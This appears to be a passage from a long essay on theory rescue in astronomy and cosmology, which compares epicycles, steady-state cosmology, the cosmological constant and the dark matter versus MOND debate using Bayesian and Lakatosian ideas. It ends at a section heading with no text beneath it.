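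The Copernican system was not clearly more accurate either. Almanacs based on either system had errors of up to about 5° for Mars. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* describes how the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared a Copernican and a Ptolemaic almanac with his own observations. For Mars, the Copernican almanac was wrong by 1°8′ and the Ptolemaic one by 2°40′. For Saturn, the Copernican almanac was wrong by 2°24′ and the Ptolemaic one by only 7′.

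### What astronomers did change

The Alfonsine Tables do contain one addition to Ptolemy's model, a slow oscillation called trepidation, which resulted from an error in his rate for the shift of the equinoxes. The equinoxes shift against the stars by 1° in about 72 years, but Ptolemy had used 1° per century. When astronomers measured the shift more accurately about a thousand years later, many trusted both values and concluded that the rate varies. They added trepidation to explain this variation, which does not exist. Ptolemy had made a similar mistake with Mercury. Poor observations convinced him that its path comes closest to the Earth at two points, so he added a circle to produce them.

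Astronomers in the Islamic world made more thorough changes. Ptolemy had come to regard his circles as parts of real spheres, and a solid sphere can't turn steadily round a point away from its centre, as the equant requires. In the thirteenth century the Persian astronomer Nasir al-Din al-Tusi found a way to imitate the equant using only steady rotations. If a circle rolls inside another of twice its diameter, a point on its rim moves back and forth along a straight line, and he used this motion to move an epicycle's centre in and out. In the fourteenth century, Ibn al-Shatir of Damascus dropped both the eccentric and the equant and added small epicycles instead.

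Ibn al-Shatir did put epicycles on epicycles. For the planets, his aim was to restore a principle that Ptolemy had broken with the equant, not to fit observations better, and his models gave nearly the same positions as Ptolemy's. Copernicus also objected to the equant and used some of the same devices. Whether Copernicus learned of them from Arabic sources is still disputed, according to the philosopher Vincenzo Crupi in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes* (Frigg, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

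### A planet on a square orbit

Epicycles can nevertheless fit almost anything. Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), proved it by writing a planet's position as a sum of rotating arrows laid end to end:

z(t) = a₁e^(ik₁t) + a₂e^(ik₂t) + … + aₙe^(ikₙt)

Here z is the planet's position in the plane as a complex number, and t is time. Each term is one circle. The size of a gives its radius, and k gives its speed and direction. If a planet repeats any continuous path of finite length, a finite number of circles can reproduce its motion as closely as one likes.

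Epicycles can even produce a square. If a circle of radius 1 carries an epicycle of radius 1/9 that turns three times as fast in the opposite direction, the farthest points of the path are 1.25 times as far from the centre as the nearest ones. Adding a third circle of radius 1/25 that turns five times as fast in the original direction raises the ratio to 1.36, compared with 1.41 for a perfect square.

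Ptolemy used one epicycle for each planet. He tied it to the Sun's average motion, which left him about five numbers to adjust for Mars: the epicycle's size, the distance and direction of the deferent's centre, and the speed and starting position of the epicycle's centre. With those he had to match every loop in the planet's path. The match would deserve little credit if he had used unlimited circles, because they could fit any path. Carman, in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo*, calls it a cliché that nobody could have refuted the system before the telescope, and argues that this is true in one sense and false in another. A supporter could always have added a circle, but any particular set of circles could fail to match the observations.

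Extra epicycles would even have helped astronomers match Tycho's observations, which were far more accurate than earlier ones. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) calculates that fairly simple changes to the circular models of the time would have been enough. Some of these changes added one or two epicycles, which astronomers could easily have managed. Johannes Kepler, who had inherited Tycho's data, replaced the circles with ellipses instead.

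### The Moon's size and the phases of Venus

Observers could see without instruments that Ptolemy's model of the Moon was wrong about its apparent size. An earlier model by Hipparchus gave the Moon's position correctly at new and full moon but not at half moon. Ptolemy corrected this with a mechanism that pulls the Moon's epicycle towards the Earth at half moon. The positions improved, but the Moon's distance now varied between about 34 and 64 units. The Moon should therefore look almost twice as wide at some times as at others, whereas its apparent width varies by only about 14 per cent. Ibn al-Shatir's model greatly reduced this error by lowering the ratio of the greatest distance to the least from 1.9 to about 1.3.

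The phases of Venus were a problem for Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets. He placed Venus's whole epicycle between the Earth and the Sun, so the side facing us should always be less than half lit. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon, so it must sometimes be on the far side of the Sun.

The phases of Venus that Galileo saw refuted Ptolemy's arrangement but not his core theory. In the 1580s Tycho had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth, and in his system Venus shows exactly those phases. Tycho had not used the phases to devise his system, so by the standards applied here they were a success for his version of the Earth-centred theory, although they could not favour it over Copernicus's.

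### Did Ptolemy predict anything new?

Carman and Díez argued in 2015 that Ptolemy's system made novel predictions. In their example, as retold by Díez and colleagues, Ptolemy could have produced Mars's backward loops with an epicycle turning in either direction. He chose the direction that gave the right changes of speed, and this choice also puts Mars closest to the Earth in the middle of each loop. Mars should therefore be brightest then, and it is. According to Carman and Díez, the historical record suggests that Ptolemy did not use Mars's brightness to build the model.

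The model also implies that Mars is brighter in some loops than in others, because the deferent is off-centre. Its centre is 6 units from the Earth, so Mars's distance in the middle of a loop should range from 60 − 6 − 39.5 = 14.5 to 60 + 6 − 39.5 = 26.5 units. The ratio of these distances is 1.83, and the true ratio is about 1.82. Díez and colleagues say that this variation is visible only with modern telescopes and that Ptolemy therefore cannot have known of it. That seems to be a mistake, since Mars is visibly brighter at its closest oppositions than at its most distant ones, by a factor of roughly five. The prediction is still impressive if Ptolemy did not use the variation to build the model.

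Whether the prediction that planets change in brightness counts as novel depends on the rival to Ptolemy's system. In the older system of Eudoxus, every planet rides on spheres centred on the Earth and stays at a constant distance, so there is no reason to expect its brightness to change. Copernicus's system implies the same changes as Ptolemy's, so observing them doesn't help us choose between the two.

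Díez and colleagues think the case is awkward for philosophers who explain a theory's successes by the parts of it that later theories kept, because Kepler kept too little of Ptolemy's theory. One reply is that Ptolemy had the right distance from the Earth to Mars, relative to the size of the orbits, and that the brightness depends only on that. Díez and colleagues answer that any theory that fits the observed positions must also get the relative positions right, so keeping them is no achievement. Ptolemy's model of the Moon is a counterexample, because it gave nearly the right directions with badly wrong distances.

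### Copernicus's advantage

If Copernicus's system was neither simpler nor clearly more accurate than Ptolemy's, it is less obvious why anyone should have preferred it before the telescope. Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued in *Why did Copernicus's research programme supersede Ptolemy's?* (1978) that several long-known facts followed from Copernicus's basic idea, while Ptolemy had to build them into his system. Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that they had largely ignored Tycho, and that some of these facts were not novel by Lakatos and Zahar's own standard because Copernicus had set out to explain them.

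Crupi tries to repair the argument with a standard that does not depend on what Copernicus had in mind. By this standard, a known fact strongly supports a core theory if it follows from that theory together with some other observed fact, but not from either alone. For example, Mars sometimes appears at a right angle to the Sun. If the planets circle the Sun, this means that Mars's orbit lies outside the Earth's. The Earth moves faster and overtakes Mars when passing between Mars and the Sun, so Mars must seem to go backward whenever it is opposite the Sun. The idea that planets circle the Earth does not imply this by itself, and Ptolemy got the right result only by tying the epicycle of each outer planet to the Sun.

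Crupi lists nine such facts, which make a good case against Ptolemy but a much weaker one against Tycho. Crupi treats Tycho's system as a variant of Ptolemy's because each planet follows the same path round the Earth in both. But if Tycho's core theory is that the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, all nine facts follow from it just as they do from Copernicus's, so the Bayes factor between the two theories is 1. *The Copernican Revolution*, Kuhn's earlier book, suggests that Copernicus's arguments had much the same effect on Tycho himself, making him less content with Ptolemy but not persuading him that the Earth moves.

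Crupi also points out that Greek astronomers already knew the nine facts in the third century BC, when Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, yet most historians think his idea won little support. Crupi is drawn to the minority view of the historian Lucio Russo, who believes that leading Greek astronomers accepted the idea and that their writings are lost. A simpler explanation for the lack of support is that a moving Earth contradicted the physics of the time, and nobody could detect the yearly shift in the stars' positions that it should cause. Both objections still applied in 1600, and Tycho's system avoided them.

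## Why did steady-state cosmology fail while the cosmological constant came back?

Cosmologists still use "epicycles" as a term of abuse. In the 1990s Fred Hoyle, Geoffrey Burbidge and Jayant Narlikar applied it to assumptions that supporters of the big bang had added to their theory. The three were defending a later version of the steady-state theory, which Hoyle had helped to found in 1948, and they had added many assumptions of their own, which failed. By contrast, the cosmological constant, which Albert Einstein added to his equations of gravity in 1917 and removed in 1931, has been part of the standard theory since about 2000.

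### A universe without a beginning

Edwin Hubble reported in 1929 that the farther away a galaxy is, the faster it seems to be receding. If the universe is expanding, it must once have been much denser. By Hubble's figures, the expansion began only about 2 billion years ago, which seemed to make the universe younger than the Earth. In 1948 Hoyle, and independently Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, proposed that the universe had no beginning. Their core theory was that the universe looks the same on a large scale from every place and at every time.

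Expansion thins matter out, so new matter has to appear to keep the density constant. If H is the expansion rate, any volume grows by a fraction 3H per unit of time, so matter must appear at a rate of 3Hρ per unit volume to keep the density at ρ. Kragh (2012), in *Quasi-Steady-State and Related Cosmological Models*, puts this at three hydrogen atoms per cubic metre every million years, far too few to detect.

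The steady-state theory was easy to test because it left so little to adjust. If the Hubble parameter H never changes, the distances between galaxies grow exponentially, so the expansion speeds up. The deceleration parameter, which is positive when the expansion is slowing down, must then be exactly −1. The theory also implies that remote regions, which we see as they were billions of years ago, should look like our own.

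Some of the evidence against steady-state theory was wrong. In 1948 two astronomers reported that distant galaxies were too red, which suggested that galaxies used to be different, but the effect was spurious. Allan Sandage later measured the deceleration parameter at about 1.2 ± 0.4, more than five standard errors from the steady-state prediction of −1. *One Hundred Years of the Cosmological Constant* (O'Raifeartaigh, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2017) explains that estimates like his made too little allowance for how galaxies change in brightness as they age. The modern value is about −0.55, which is closer to the steady-state prediction than to Sandage's result.

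Counts of radio sources were a more serious problem. If sources of equal power are spread evenly through space, one that looks four times fainter is twice as far away, and a sphere with twice the radius holds eight times as many sources. In a steady-state universe, expansion weakens distant sources further, so astronomers who extend their count to sources four times fainter should find fewer than eight times as many. Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge found more than eight times as many. Radio sources must then have been more common or more powerful in the past, which the theory ruled out. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013) adds that the theory couldn't explain the distribution of quasars, which are very bright and distant objects.

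Ryle's counts of radio sources took some years to settle, but by the early 1960s nearly all radio astronomers thought them conclusive. Supporters of the steady-state theory looked for other explanations of the counts or changed the theory. In 1966 Hoyle and Narlikar suggested that we live in a bubble where the creation of matter has temporarily stopped. This removed the conflict with the counts by giving up the claim that the universe looks the same from everywhere.

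### The microwave background

In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint microwaves coming equally from all directions, which they had at first taken for noise in their antenna. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted such radiation in 1948. They reasoned that the young universe was hot and full of free electrons, which scatter light and make a gas opaque. When it had cooled to about 3,000 kelvins (K, degrees above absolute zero), the electrons joined nuclei to form atoms, and light could travel freely. Expansion has since stretched the light about 1,100 times, so its temperature should now be

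3,000 / 1,100 ≈ 2.7 K

Alpher and Herman could not work out the radiation's temperature so precisely. According to Ćirković and Perović (2017), in *Alternative Explanations of the Cosmic Microwave Background*, they and their teacher George Gamow gave values between 5 and 50 K. With a range that wide, the theory gets little credit for predicting the temperature. But a hot early universe also implies that the radiation is nearly the same in all directions and has a thermal spectrum, the mix of wavelengths that an opaque body at a single temperature gives off. Penzias and Wilson had measured only one wavelength, so measuring the rest of the spectrum could still test the theory.

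The steady-state theory gave no reason to expect the radiation at all. In Kragh's judgement, the discovery killed a theory that was already dying.

### Starlight and iron whiskers

Anyone who wanted to keep an eternal universe now needed another source for the microwaves. One suggestion was that they came from a huge number of radio galaxies too close together to tell apart. If patches of sky contain an average of N randomly scattered sources, their brightness varies by a fraction of about 1/√N. Known galaxies would have given a variation of 0.6 per cent, but measurements soon limited the variation to less than 0.1 per cent, so there had to be at least 36 times as many sources as known galaxies. Michael Rowan-Robinson's 1974 version also implied that the spectrum would depart from the thermal shape at short wavelengths, and later measurements showed that it did not.

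Hoyle preferred starlight, and he often pointed to a coincidence in its favour. Ordinary matter averages about 4.2 × 10⁻²⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, and roughly a quarter of it is helium. Fusing hydrogen into a kilogram of helium releases about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules. If stars had made all the helium, they would have released

0.25 × (4.2 × 10⁻²⁸) × (6.4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per cubic metre

and the microwave background contains 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. *Quasi-Steady State Cosmology*, a later defence of Hoyle's approach, argues that believers in the big bang have to dismiss this as chance. They can do so without much strain. If the ratio of two unrelated energies could lie anywhere between 1/100 and 100, it would come within a factor of two of 1 about 15 per cent of the time. The match looks better when it is stated as a temperature (3.1 K against 2.7 K), but only because temperature varies with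 the fourth root of the energy.

Starlight does not have the spectrum of a body at 2.7 K, so something, such as dust, had to absorb it and re-emit it at longer wavelengths many times. David Layzer and a colleague calculated in 1973 that round grains would have to contain about ten times as much matter as all the shining stars. Hoyle, Narlikar and Chandra Wickramasinghe therefore turned to long thin grains, which absorb microwaves much better for their weight. They began with graphite needles and later added iron "whiskers". Physicists had studied such whiskers in the laboratory, but no astronomer had found any in space.

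In 1975 Hoyle also proposed that the masses of particles vary from place to place and fall to zero at a distant boundary. Electrons with almost no mass scatter light extremely strongly, so the boundary would be opaque, and radiation from it would have a perfect thermal spectrum and no variations of its own. For some years Narlikar and Narayan Rana could claim that this model fitted the measurements better than the big bang did.

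NASA's COBE satellite, launched in 1989, tested all these proposals. It found that the microwave background has a thermal spectrum at 2.73 K, with distortions of at most a few parts in 100,000. In 1992 its scientists also reported temperature variations of about one part in 100,000 across the sky, which refuted Hoyle's 1975 theory.

The spectrum was harder to explain with dust. In the original steady-state universe, dust has always had the same temperature, but expansion stretches the radiation from distant dust and makes it look cooler. Radiation from near and far dust would therefore combine into a mixture of temperatures, which does not have a thermal spectrum. We would see a thermal spectrum only if the dust were so thick that it hid all but the nearest part of it.

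### The quasi-steady-state model

Hoyle, Burbidge and Narlikar published a new version in 1993. The universe was still eternal, but matter appeared in bursts, and the universe swelled and shrank while it slowly grew:

R(t) = e^(t/P) × [1 + α cos(2πt/Q)]

Here R is the distance between two typical galaxies. In 1994 they set Q at 40 billion years, P at 800 billion and α at 0.75. With these values, R varies by a factor of about seven within each cycle but grows by only 5 per cent from one cycle to the next.

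The oscillation helped with both of the old problems. Wright notes in *Comments on the Quasi-Steady-State Cosmology* that it allowed about 200 billion years for producing the microwaves, compared with 4 billion in the original theory. It could also explain the surplus of faint radio sources, because some of them would date from a time when the universe was larger. But light from that time would since have shifted to shorter wavelengths and would look bluer. Wright calculated that 75 to 90 per cent of the sources in the brightest sample that showed the surplus should be blueshifted, whereas distant radio galaxies are redshifted.

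The model's supporters replied in *Note on a Comment by Edward L. Wright* that this was a "tactical" issue that didn't affect the basic model. They fitted the counts with three classes of radio source, put the more powerful ones in the denser periods, and said a fourth class would give the model "extra scope". With so much freedom to adjust the model, the fit is weak evidence for it, just as Seeliger's fit was weak evidence for his dust clouds around the Sun.

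Dust thick enough to produce the microwaves should also block light from whatever lies behind it. Ćirković and Perović report that, at millimetre wavelengths, the dust whiskers would have an optical depth of about 100 towards galaxies whose light has been stretched threefold. Only e⁻¹⁰⁰ of that light, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, would get through, yet astronomers observe such galaxies without difficulty.

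The variations in temperature were even harder to explain. *Inhomogeneities in the Microwave Background Radiation* attributes them to the most recent generation of galaxy clusters, whose light the whiskers have not yet smoothed out. This explains why the variations exist but not how they depend on scale. Cosmologists describe that dependence with an index n, which is close to 1 if the original unevenness was about equally strong on all scales. The quasi-steady-state model implied an n of 3, but COBE measured 1.2 ± 0.3 and its successor WMAP measured 0.972 ± 0.013. Balloon experiments and WMAP also found that patches of certain sizes stand out, as they would if sound waves had travelled through a hot early gas. The quasi-steady-state universe was never filled with such gas, so the model gives no reason to expect this pattern.

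The model did make one risky prediction, that expansion should not have stretched any galaxy's light by much more than a factor of six. Astronomers have since found galaxies whose light has been stretched by more than a factor of fifteen.

Ćirković and Perović argue that the search for suitable dust had become "degenerative" in Lakatos's sense by 2000. But they stress that able cosmologists, some of whom accepted the big bang, took dust seriously in the 1970s, and that agreement on the origin of the microwaves took about three decades. This seems fair, since the starlight and dust explanation was testable in 1975 and COBE later made it very hard to defend. Supporters complained that they never got time on the Hubble Space Telescope, but Narlikar himself admitted, in a review with Thanu Padmanabhan that Kragh quotes, that the model needed clear predictions instead of "post facto explanations".

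### Einstein's extra term

Einstein wanted to apply general relativity to the whole universe. He assumed that matter is spread evenly and, because the known stars move slowly, that the universe neither expands nor contracts. His equations had no such solution unless the universe was empty. In a simplified form, with the constant Λ that he added, they say

R″/R = −(4πG/3)ρ + Λc²/3

where R″ is the acceleration of the distance R, G is the strength of gravity and c the speed of light. Gravity pulls matter together and Λ pushes it apart. The universe can stay still only if the two terms cancel, which requires

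Λc² = 4πGρ

This balance is unstable. If the universe expands by 1 per cent, its density falls by about 3 per cent, and so does the pull of gravity. Λ does not change, so its push exceeds gravity's pull and the expansion accelerates. A slight contraction also accelerates, because gravity's pull then exceeds the push. Einstein overlooked this in 1917, and Arthur Eddington pointed it out in 1930.

The constant was ad hoc when Einstein introduced it. He told the mathematician Felix Klein that most colleagues would think it a "superfluous stunt", and his attempts to measure it from the motions of stars failed. It is less clear whether he changed the core theory. The principles behind his equations allow the extra term, and Richard Tolman wrote to him in 1931 that setting it to zero without a measurement was arbitrary. On that view, zero had always been an auxiliary hypothesis. Either way, the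 constant protected the belief in a static universe. If Einstein had given up that belief, he could have predicted a changing universe twelve years before Hubble's paper.

Einstein dropped the cosmological constant in April 1931, arguing that his static universe was unstable and that Hubble's observations had made the constant unnecessary.

Gamow wrote in 1956 that Einstein had called the cosmological constant the biggest blunder of his life. Nobody has found the remark in Einstein's papers. Gamow was fond of pranks, and a navy colleague disputed his account of how often he visited Einstein. The astronomer Mario Livio concluded in 2013 that Einstein probably never said it. O'Raifeartaigh and Mitton (2018), in *Interrogating the Legend of Einstein's "Biggest Blunder"*, think he very likely did, because the physicist John Wheeler recalled overhearing the remark and Alpher remembered something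 similar. Both men told their stories some forty years after Gamow's was published, so their accounts are not fully independent of his. Einstein clearly disliked the term, though, and in 1947 he wrote to Georges Lemaître, a pioneer of expanding models, that he had "always had a bad conscience" about it.

### Why the constant came back

Other cosmologists had kept using the cosmological constant. A positive constant makes an expanding universe older, which helped reconcile its estimated age with the Earth's until astronomers found that Hubble had badly underestimated the distances of galaxies. In 1967 several physicists used the constant to explain why so many quasars had similar redshifts, but they dropped the explanation when observers found quasars with larger redshifts. A sceptic in 1980 therefore had good reason to expect that another attempt to use the constant to rescue a theory would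 fail.

The case that built up over the next two decades was different because several lines of evidence pointed to the same number. Cosmologists measure each ingredient of the universe as a share of the density that makes space flat, so that ordinary school geometry holds. The theory of inflation, in which the universe expanded enormously in its first instant, implied that the shares add up to 1. Matter seemed to supply no more than 0.3, and from 1984 some cosmologists suggested that a cosmological constant supplied the other 0.7. The ages of the oldest stars also supported a constant. At a modern expansion rate of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years), a flat universe containing only matter would be 9.3 billion years old, younger than those stars. With a constant of 0.7, it is 13.5 billion years old.

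Two teams then set out to measure how fast the expansion was slowing. They used type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly equal power, whose apparent brightness shows how far away they are. In 1998 and 1999 both teams reported that distant supernovae were too faint, and so too far away, for a universe that is slowing down. The expansion was speeding up. In terms of the shares, the result was roughly

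matter − constant ≈ −0.4

In 2000 two balloon experiments measured the sizes of patches in the microwave background and found

matter + constant ≈ 1.0 ± 0.04

Together these give 0.3 for matter and 0.7 for the constant, and astronomers had already found the same value for matter by studying galaxies. With three measurements and only two unknowns, the constant could easily have failed this test. Its value also matched one proposed more than a decade before the supernova results.

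In *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, Lahav and Massimi (2014) ask whether dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, is a new ingredient of the universe, as Neptune was a new planet, or a sign that general relativity is wrong, as Mercury's orbit was for Newton's law. They would keep general relativity until someone refutes it, because of its good record, much as Le Verrier argued for Newton's law. If dark energy is exactly constant, observations can't show whether it is a substance or a change in the law. Erwin Schrödinger showed in 1918 that the cosmological constant term can be moved to the other side of Einstein's equations, where it describes a substance with negative pressure. Nobody can explain the constant's size either, and estimates from quantum theory are as much as 10¹²⁰ times too large.

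### Is it really constant?

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always −1. To look for change, they usually fit

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The best recent data come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. The sound waves of the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and DESI uses that distance as a ruler to trace the expansion.

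In March 2025 the DESI team reported that its data, combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, favoured dark energy that is now weakening. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) lists how strong this preference was with and without each of three supernova catalogues. The table's last two columns are rough calculations from those figures.

| Added to DESI's data | Preference for change | Best-fitting version against a constant | Bayes factor if 1 per cent of versions fit well |
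|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave background | 3.1σ | 500 | 5 |
| The same, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8σ | 200 | 2 |
| The same, with Union3 supernovae | 3.8σ | 7,000 | 70 |
| The same, with DESY5 supernovae | 4.2σ | 37,000 | 370 |

The third column shows how many times more probable the data are under the best-fitting values of w₀ and wₐ than under a cosmological constant. Cosmologists chose those values after seeing the data, so the hypothesis that dark energy changes incurs the same penalty for vagueness as the unseen planet in Jaynes's formula. *The Coherence Principle* gives the usual approximation, which multiplies this ratio by the share of the allowed range of values that fits the data well. If that share is 1 per cent, the evidence for change ranges from almost none to strong, depending on which supernova data one trusts.

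This is Duhem's problem again, since a calibration error in a supernova catalogue could look like a change in dark energy. *Beyond $j=1$* (2026) also warns that the results are not independent. They share the DESI and microwave data, so one can't multiply the factors together.

Evidence since then has pointed both ways. In June 2026 Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported astronomers' relief that the acceleration itself had survived a challenge. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) says that a result from this year moved part of the evidence back towards a constant. In September a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae again suggested that dark energy may be changing, according to Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. Quanta Magazine's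 *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey, published in November, do not quite fit the standard theory. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. DESI's next release should help by measuring w₀ and wₐ about 1.8 times more precisely, according to *Probing Physics Beyond the Standard Model through Combined Analyses* (2026).

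### Did Einstein's rescue succeed after all?

Lemaître wrote in 1949 that scientists have often made discoveries for reasons that later proved unsatisfactory, and that the cosmological constant might be one such discovery. Some people now say that Einstein's real blunder was to drop the constant. O'Raifeartaigh and Mitton find this unhistorical, since in 1931 Einstein was looking for the simplest model that fitted the observations and had no evidence that the universe's expansion was accelerating.

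The evidence that the cosmological constant is not zero is unrelated to Einstein's reason for proposing it in 1917, so the constant's return does not vindicate his use of it. He added it to keep the universe static, but the universe is expanding. His static model also required the constant's share of the energy density to be half that of matter. That would be 0.15 today, and the measured share is nearly five times as large.

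By the same standard, Hoyle deserves some credit. The field he introduced to create matter acts much like a positive cosmological constant, and inflation theory uses the same exponential expansion. But the steady-state theory required an unchanging universe, and its defenders had to add new kinds of dust grain, new classes of radio source and finally a universe that oscillates. The cosmological constant revived in 1998 had only one adjustable number, and supernovae, the microwave background and estimates of the amount of matter gave consistent values for it. If dark energy turns out to change over time, the model will need at least one more adjustable number.

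## Is unseen matter or a changed law of gravity the better answer to the motions of galaxies?

Dark matter, like dark energy, is a main ingredient of the universe that nobody has identified. In the standard theory, it outweighs ordinary matter by more than five to one. Astronomers infer it because stars circle their galaxies, and galaxies move within clusters, faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Supposing that unseen matter exists rescues the law of gravity by changing an assumption about how much matter there is. The main alternative is to change the law. In *The Dark Side of the Universe*, De Rújula (2021) asks whether dark matter will be found, as Neptune was, or prove not to exist, like Vulcan.

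### Zwicky's eight galaxies

In 1933 the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky worked out how fast the galaxies in the Coma cluster ought to move. He assumed 800 galaxies of a billion solar masses each, in a sphere with a radius of about a million light years. If such a cluster is neither collapsing nor flying apart, the average squared speed of its galaxies is

v² = (3/5) × GM/R

where M is the cluster's mass and R its radius. This gives about 80 km/s. Zwicky had speeds along the line of sight for eight of the galaxies, and they were spread out by about 1,000 km/s.

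The mass needed to hold a cluster together grows with the square of its galaxies' speeds. Coma therefore needed about 3 × (1,000/80)², or 470, times the mass Zwicky had assumed, where the 3 allows for motion across the line of sight. He wrote "at least 400 times" and concluded that, if this held up, there was far more dark matter than luminous matter. His list has a question mark beside one of the eight speeds. Without that speed, the spread falls to about 700 km/s and the factor to about 230, which would still mean far more dark matter than luminous matter.

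The factor was still much too high, partly because astronomers then badly misjudged cosmic distances. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (Reynolds, 2018) gives a modern value of about 30. X-ray telescopes later showed that some of the missing mass is hot gas between the galaxies.

Beyne and Marinoni (2026), in *Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology*, argue that Zwicky's dark matter was not the ad hoc rescue of Newton's law that histories usually present. Astronomers had been discussing dark bodies in the Milky Way since at least 1904, and Zwicky had reasons to expect more of them elsewhere. In 1932 Einstein and Willem de Sitter had proposed a simple model of the expanding universe that needed about a thousand times more matter than Hubble had found in luminous galaxies. De Sitter thought this possible because his estimate of a typical galaxy's mass was 385 times Hubble's. Zwicky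 noted that his own factor of 400 roughly agreed with Einstein and de Sitter's view.

So Zwicky did not propose dark matter only to explain Coma, and it was not ad hoc in the sense used here. But the match between 385 and 400 is less close than it looks. Zwicky's starting mass for a galaxy was about four times Hubble's, so his result per galaxy was about four times de Sitter's. In 1957, using new estimates, he concluded that the data did not fit the Einstein–de Sitter model. Better support for Zwicky comes from the independent test he proposed in 1937, which was to measure galaxies' masses from how much they bend passing light. Beyne and Marinoni add that their argument does not automatically apply to modern dark matter, which is supposed to be a new kind of substance.

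### Galaxies that spin too fast

A star at distance r from the centre of its galaxy should move at roughly

v = √(GM/r)

where M is the mass inside its orbit. Beyond the visible edge M should hardly grow, so speeds should fall with distance, as they do for the planets. In 1970 Vera Rubin and Kent Ford found that the mass of the Andromeda galaxy kept rising as far out as they could measure. Rubin's team later measured 21 spiral galaxies, and none showed the expected fall. If the speed stays constant, the mass inside r must grow in proportion to r, far beyond most of the starlight.

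The obvious candidates for dark matter were ordinary objects too faint to see, such as failed stars and black holes. When one of these passes in front of a distant star, its gravity briefly makes the star look brighter. De Rújula reports that EROS, a French search for such events, excluded objects between about a ten-millionth of the Sun's mass and 15 solar masses as the main component of our galaxy's dark matter. Most cosmologists now suppose that dark matter consists of unknown particles.

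### Milgrom's rule

In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed that the law itself changes where gravity is very weak. His theory is called modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. The change sets in around an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, some eighty billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. Far above a₀, Newton's law holds. Far below it, a body that should accelerate at g by Newton's law accelerates at √(g × a₀) instead, which is more. For a circular orbit the acceleration is v²/r and g is GM/r², so

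v²/r = √(GMa₀)/r

v⁴ = GMa₀

The distance has cancelled out, so the speed is the same everywhere in the outer parts of a galaxy. For one with 60 billion solar masses of stars and gas (1.19 × 10⁴¹ kilograms),

v = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 1.19 × 10⁴¹ × 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰)^(1/4) ≈ 176,000 m/s

or 176 km/s. At 100,000 light years from the centre, Newton's law gives only 92 km/s for the same galaxy. To get 176 km/s with Newton's law, one has to add enough unseen matter to bring the total within that distance to 3.7 times the visible mass.

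MOND changes the core theory, as Asaph Hall did when he altered the exponent in Newton's law of gravity. Unlike Hall's law, MOND has no noticeable effect on the Moon, whose acceleration is more than 20 million times a₀.

### The case for MOND

Milgrom chose his rule, MOND, to make rotation curves flat, so their flatness is no evidence for it. But MOND also implies that a galaxy's total mass of stars and gas is proportional to exactly the fourth power of its rotation speed, whatever the galaxy's size. Astronomers already knew that brighter spirals rotate faster, but this relation is more specific. MOND also implies that galaxies whose stars lie far apart depart from Newton's law even near their centres, because gravity is weak throughout them. Milgrom predicted this in 1983, when observers had measured hardly any such galaxies, and observations confirmed it in the 1990s.

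Duerr and Wolf's *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) describes another regularity. Wherever a galaxy's light has a bump or a dip, its rotation curve has one too, even in galaxies where dark matter supposedly supplies most of the gravity. In 2016 Stacy McGaugh and two colleagues compared the pull of the visible matter with the actual acceleration at about 2,700 points in 153 galaxies. The points followed a single curve, with little more scatter than measurement error would cause. Fitting a rotation curve with dark matter usually means adjusting two numbers for each galaxy's halo, whereas MOND uses the same a₀ for every galaxy. Duerr and Wolf criticize MOND but grant that it predicts better than the standard theory on the scale of galaxies.

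### The case for dark matter

Dark matter is most successful at explaining the early universe. Before atoms formed, gravity pulled ordinary matter into the denser regions and the pressure of light pushed it back out, which made sound waves. Light does not push on dark matter, whose gravity kept pulling inward. This affects how strongly the microwave background varies on different scales. A plot of this variation against scale has a series of peaks. The second and third peaks are about equally high, as expected with dark matter, whereas with ordinary matter alone the third should be clearly lower. In 1999 McGaugh correctly predicted the ratio of the first peak to the second by assuming there was no dark matter, but the third peak turned out too high for that assumption. Duerr and Wolf point out that cosmologists had calculated the pattern for the standard theory long before anyone measured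 it.

The bending of light by clusters, the test Zwicky suggested, also shows that they contain more mass than their visible matter can supply. The best-known case is the Bullet Cluster, where two clusters have passed through each other. Their galaxies passed through almost without colliding, while their gas clouds ran into each other and lagged behind. The gas outweighs the stars, so if visible matter were the only source of gravity, light should bend most around the gas. In 2006 Douglas Clowe and colleagues showed that it bends most around the galaxies. This is very hard to explain by changing the law of gravity alone, but it doesn't refute a version of MOND that includes some unseen matter in clusters.

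### Rescues on both sides

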